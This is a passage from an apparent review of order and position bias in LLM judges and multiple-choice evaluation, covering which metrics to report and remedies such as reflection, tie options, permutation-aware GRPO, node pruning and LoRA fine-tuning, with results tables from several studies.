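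When Rajput and colleagues asked JEV a separate yes/no question about each option, adding options barely changed the scores, but the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. For a short list, an evaluator can instead remove the weakest candidate, run all the orders again and check whether the winner changes.

### What to report beside the average

Four figures would expose most of the order problems that a balanced average hides.

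| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Result for each order | Each candidate's share of wins in each slot |
| Share of locked comparisons | Comparisons with the same most common letter in every order, next to the share expected by chance |
| Slot and letter shares | How often the model chose each slot and letter over the balanced prompts |
| Flip rate | Comparisons in which the winner changes with the order, next to the rate for exact repeats |

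Reporting results separately for each order can change how a headline score is interpreted. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that scored 94.9% in a test where the reply people preferred always came first. Running both orders showed that it chose whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. In the hiring tests of *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four judges picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

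If a judge gives graded verdicts, the evaluator can separate its preference for a candidate from its preference for a slot in each pair. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). Let v₁ be the score when candidate X is A and v₂ the score when X is B. The preference for X is (v₁ − v₂)/2 and the preference for slot A is (v₁ + v₂)/2. If the judge answers "A much better" (+2) and then "A slightly better" (+1), the preference for X is 0.5 and the preference for slot A is 1.5. X wins on average, even though the judge's preference for the slot was stronger. The formulas treat the steps between verdicts as equal, and they are less reliable at the ends of the scale.

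Slot and letter shares are easy to misread. Rotating the options doesn't even out a biased model's letter shares: a model that always answers B still has a B share of 100%. *DiSCo* (2026), a test of cultural preferences, found that most letters received a share of answers within five points of 25% after four rotations, and treats this as confirmation that rotation had controlled the letter preference. Nearly even shares instead suggest that the models had little overall letter preference, or that their preferences on different questions cancelled out, so the share of locked comparisons has to be reported too.

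*One Bias Score, Two Factors* shows that exam accuracy under any two rotations of the option order can't differ by more than the flip rate, which includes locked comparisons. It recommends reporting accuracy too.

Some evaluators record a tie whenever changing the order changes the verdict. This removes the influence of position on the winner, but it also discards correct verdicts. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the rule lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. Reporting these disagreements separately is safer and lets readers decide how to count them.

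All four figures depend on reading the model's replies correctly, so evaluators should keep the raw text, along with the model version, client software and reasoning setting. Won and colleagues first used a program that counted any A or B in a reply as a choice. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The program extracted letters from those sentences, and the dilemma appeared locked.

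## Can slot preference be reduced at its source?

Balancing cancels the model's slot preference across prompts but doesn't remove it. Evaluators have also tried to weaken the preference itself by changing the question or the model. Some of these changes make verdicts much more stable, but none has reliably stopped order from affecting a direct comparison.

### The slot next to the article

Zarei and colleagues tested changes to the question in detail. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles that The Guardian published between July and October 2025. To limit the effect of length, the model rewrote each summary until its word count, checked by a program, was within 10% of a target set at a tenth of the article's length. This cut the longer summary's share of wins from about 74% to 57%. Four judges compared all six pairs of summaries for each article in both orders, once with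 the article above the summaries and once with it below.

The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge flipped when it had to pick a summary, split by the slot it chose both times.

| Judge | Article above: first slot | Article above: second slot | Article below: first slot | Article below: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
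| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The slot next to the article (the first when the article is above the candidates, the second when it is below) won more of the flips in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Moving the article reversed the favoured slot for every judge except GPT-4o-mini, so a slot preference measured in one layout can't correct results from another. Alternating the two layouts wouldn't balance a comparison either, because DeepSeek-V3.1's preference was much stronger with the article above.

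An evaluator can't easily predict which pairs will flip. The pairs that flipped averaged 0.876 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, and the consistent pairs averaged 0.868.

### Ties and reflection

Letting the judge answer "Equal", a remedy aimed at close pairs, raised total order disagreement in six of the eight combinations when used on its own. This total counts both flips and pairs called a tie in only one order. With the article above, GPT-5-mini's flips fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but it called a tie in only one order for another 26.4%. A one-sided tie is a milder fault than a reversed verdict, so the total is a harsh measure of this remedy. One-sided ties don't explain the result for DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same layout, where it answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs and its flips rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

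Zarei and colleagues also tried reflection, in which the judge studies each summary separately before comparing the two. It reads the article with one summary and comments on that summary's consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It sees only one summary while commenting, so the order of the pair can't affect what it writes. The judge then gets both summaries with their comments and picks the better summary on each criterion. Reflection differs from letting a model reason about the pair, which had an uncertain effect on position lock in the tests by Won and colleagues.

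Together, "Equal" and reflection cut total disagreement by 44% to 65%. For GPT-4o-mini with the article below, disagreement was 82.2% with neither change, 61.1% with "Equal" alone, 63.2% with reflection alone and 36.4% with both.

These reductions are relative to forced choices on each criterion, which were usually less stable than a single forced choice on overall quality. Compared with the overall choice, the combination reduced disagreement by a fifth to two-thirds in seven cases and raised it in one, from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article above. This comparison is rough because it matches four verdicts on single criteria against one on overall quality.

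A judge that always answers "Equal" would give the same verdict in every order but would be useless, so a test of stability has to count consistent winners separately from consistent ties.

| Judge | Overall forced choice: same winner | Overall forced choice: flip | Both changes: same winner | Both changes: tie in both orders | Both changes: tie in one order | Both changes: flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
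| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47% | 53% | 23% | 59% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 28% | 13% | 51% | 26% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | 27% | 15% | 67% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 75% | 25% | 25% | 64% | 9% | 3% |

Most of the stability comes from ties, and the judges chose far fewer consistent winners than before. Many of the ties were on coherence and fluency, where the summaries hardly differed. The summaries differed more on informativeness, and GPT-OSS-120b chose the same winner in both orders for 66% of pairs on that criterion. But total disagreement on informativeness was higher than under the overall forced choice in six of the eight combinations. Flips were less frequent in all eight, so the main benefit is that the judge reverses its choice less often and declares a tie more often.

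GPT-4o-mini benefited least. When it saw the same summaries in both orders, it changed its choice 42% to 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so they can't tell whether the more stable verdicts are also better.

Both changes work with hosted models because they need only text. Reflection takes one extra call per candidate, and its comments can be reused in each of that candidate's comparisons. Four candidates therefore need four calls on top of the 12 comparisons.

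### Scoring candidates one at a time

Scoring each candidate alone removes any order among candidates, but the prompt often still lists what each score means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that judges favour certain places in that list. Six open-weight judges scored chatbot replies, stories and summaries from 1 to 5, with the five score descriptions shown in ten balanced orders. A judge unaffected by order would have chosen each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% and the last 31.4%. When the list runs from 1 to 5, as usual, a preference for the last place would raise scores.

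Every candidate faces the same list, so this bias doesn't directly favour one of them, but it can still change the ranking. When the researchers averaged ten balanced orders instead of repeating the usual order ten times, the top-ranked of four candidates changed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because a judge at temperature 0 nearly always repeats the same whole-number score and several candidates can share the highest one.

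A prompt that asks for scores on several criteria also puts those criteria in an order. A criterion's position in that order affected its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

A few random orders are enough for most judges. Averaging over ten balanced orders of the score descriptions brought the scores closer to human ratings. Three orders achieved 70% of that gain and five achieved 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times achieved only 8%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. But the correlation with human ratings rose only modestly, by at most 0.083, and some of the less biased judges showed no clear improvement.

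Changing the wording helped less. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and writing the scores as prose instead of a list made the bias about 20% stronger. Adding a worked reference point for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

### Training across orders

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, train a model to choose the same candidate in every order. They adapt group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO averages rewards separately for each prompt, whereas their version, PA-GRPO, averages them across several orders of the same comparison. It uses both orders of a pair, or the four rotations and one reversal of a four-option question, with eight replies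 to each order.

Apart from small terms for length and format, the reward for a reply is

r = correctness + consistency

Each term is +1 or −1. With two candidates, a reply is consistent if it picks the same candidate as its counterpart in the other order. With four, it must pick the candidate chosen most often across all 40 replies. The model then learns from each reply's advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is the reply's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all the orders.

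Suppose a judge always answers A, and the better candidate is A in the first order and B in the second. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal from this pair, because all eight replies to each prompt get the same reward. In PA-GRPO, replies to the first order get 1 − 1 = 0 and replies to the second get −1 − 1 = −2. Across both orders, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes A more likely in the first order and less likely in the second, so the model has to use the content to tell the two orders apart.

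The table shows how often each model chose the same candidate in both orders on two tests of LLM judges. Training for the ordinary GRPO models also used several orders, but treated each order as a separate prompt.

| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 56.3% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | MT-Bench | 83.4% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
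| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | 34.8% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 45.5% | 62.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | JudgeBench | 62.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement, and PA-GRPO adds between 1 and 7 points. On JudgeBench, the harder test, the trained models still flipped on 25% to 42% of pairs.

Some of the stability also depends on the layout used in training, where the letters stayed in order and each candidate's letter changed with its slot. On a third test, PreferenceBench, the trained Llama model made the same choice for 87.2% of pairs when slots and letters changed together, but for only 66.9% when just the order changed and 62.8% when just the letters did. Shuffled training had a similar limit in *Maya a1*, where it removed most flips on real questions but left a preference that appeared when the options were identical.

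PA-GRPO requires examples with known answers, 16 or 40 sampled replies for each one, and access to the model's weights. An evaluator who uses a hosted model normally can't apply it, but the company that trains the model could.

### Pruning and an "I don't know" option

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, delete part of the model instead of retraining it. They shuffle the options of 32 questions and record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for each order. For each question, they subtract the average state behind its correct answers from the average behind its wrong ones. Only the order of the options differs, so they treat the average difference, b, as the effect of order. A matrix W converts the model's final state into a score for every token. Bias node pruning finds the rows i with the largest values of

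Σⱼ bᵢWᵢⱼ

and sets them to zero. The researchers removed 32 rows from Llama-3 and Mistral and 128 from Bloomz.

Their second method adds "I don't know" to the options, then ignores it and takes the most probable remaining option, so the model can never abstain, as it can with "Equal". The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science exam.

| Model | Neither | Pruning | "I don't know" | Both |
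|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
| Bloomz-7b1 | 43.9% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 69.5% |

The extra option helped all three models, but pruning did not help Mistral. These results take each model's answer from the first token. Llama-3's written answers scored 65.7% with neither remedy, slightly higher than the first-token score with both remedies in the table. The same was true on the other two exams, so much of Llama-3's apparent gain could come from fixing a problem with reading first tokens.

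Pruning requires access to the model's weights, but adding an "I don't know" option takes only a few extra tokens and works with hosted models. The added option raised the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old, on two of three exams and lowered it slightly on the third. The option's wording matters. Replacing "I don't know" with "I know the answer" cut Mistral's accuracy on one exam from 48.6% to 9.7%.

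### Cheaper voting and light fine-tuning

*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* presents two methods. The first, BaQCKV, is the vote over many orders that reuses the model's processing of the shared text. If the shared text has S tokens, the options have O tokens and there are k orders, the share of tokens saved is

(k − 1)S / [k(S + O)]

Processing a 300-token passage once, rather than again for each of 24 orders of 100 tokens of options, reduces the tokens processed by 72%. For all six orders of three résumés, processing the job advert once saves only 7%, based on the average lengths in Du and Liu's study.

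On three models with about 3 billion parameters each, BaQCKV cut token use by 36% to 55% and running time by 84% to 95%. For questions with eight options, the researchers used at most 24 of the 40,320 possible orders, so a different sample could give a different answer. An evaluator can run the same vote on a hosted model but can't manage its cache in this way.

The other method, LoRA-1, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It needs no answer key, because its training loss measures how much each option's log-probability varies when the order changes. An extra term penalises spreading probability evenly over the options, since a model could otherwise remove the variation that way.

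LoRA-1 roughly halved, on average across three models and four exams, the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed. A training run cost $6 to $9, and the trained model needs only one prompt per question. Like BaQCKV, LoRA-1 requires access to the model itself.

The add-on can fail on questions unlike those used in training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on telecoms questions and tested it on science questions with eight options. Accuracy fell from 48.9% to 13.7%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and reversing the options changed 99.5% of answers, up from 65.4%. Yet the variance of each option's probability across orders also fell, from 0.0046 to 0.0012, so an option's probability typically moved by only about 3.5 percentage points between orders. The model was probably giving all eight options similar probabilities, with the same slot's probability slightly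 higher almost every time.

The average gains are also uncertain because the paper's tables contradict each other. One lists Phi-2's starting accuracy on the science exam as 63.0%, and another lists it as 15.8%. The summary of the transfer tests also reports gains for a Llama model that failed in the detailed results.

### Which measures replace reordering?

Only scoring candidates separately removes the need to reorder them, although the score descriptions still need shuffling.

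| Measure | Works with a hosted model | Orders still needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Equal" with reflection | Yes | Both orders of each pair |
| Separate scoring | Yes | Three to five orders of the score descriptions |
| "I don't know" option | Yes | As many as before |
| Pruning | No | As many as before |
| BaQCKV | Only the vote, without the cache | As many as before, at a lower cost each |
| PA-GRPO or LoRA-1 | No | Possibly one, after a check on real comparisons |

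Scoring 20 applicants one at a time, with three orders of the score descriptions, takes 60 prompts, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 380. For a shortlist of three, scoring takes nine prompts, while comparing all three together in all six orders takes six and is more likely to reveal small differences.

An "Equal" option and reflection reduce the number of reversed verdicts, but the evaluator still has to run both orders to see a one-sided tie. Training is the only change to the model that might let an evaluator use a single order in a direct comparison. Before relying on a trained model for a large job, the evaluator should run a sample of the real comparisons in several orders and count the flips directly, because LoRA-1's variance measure improved while its answers collapsed.
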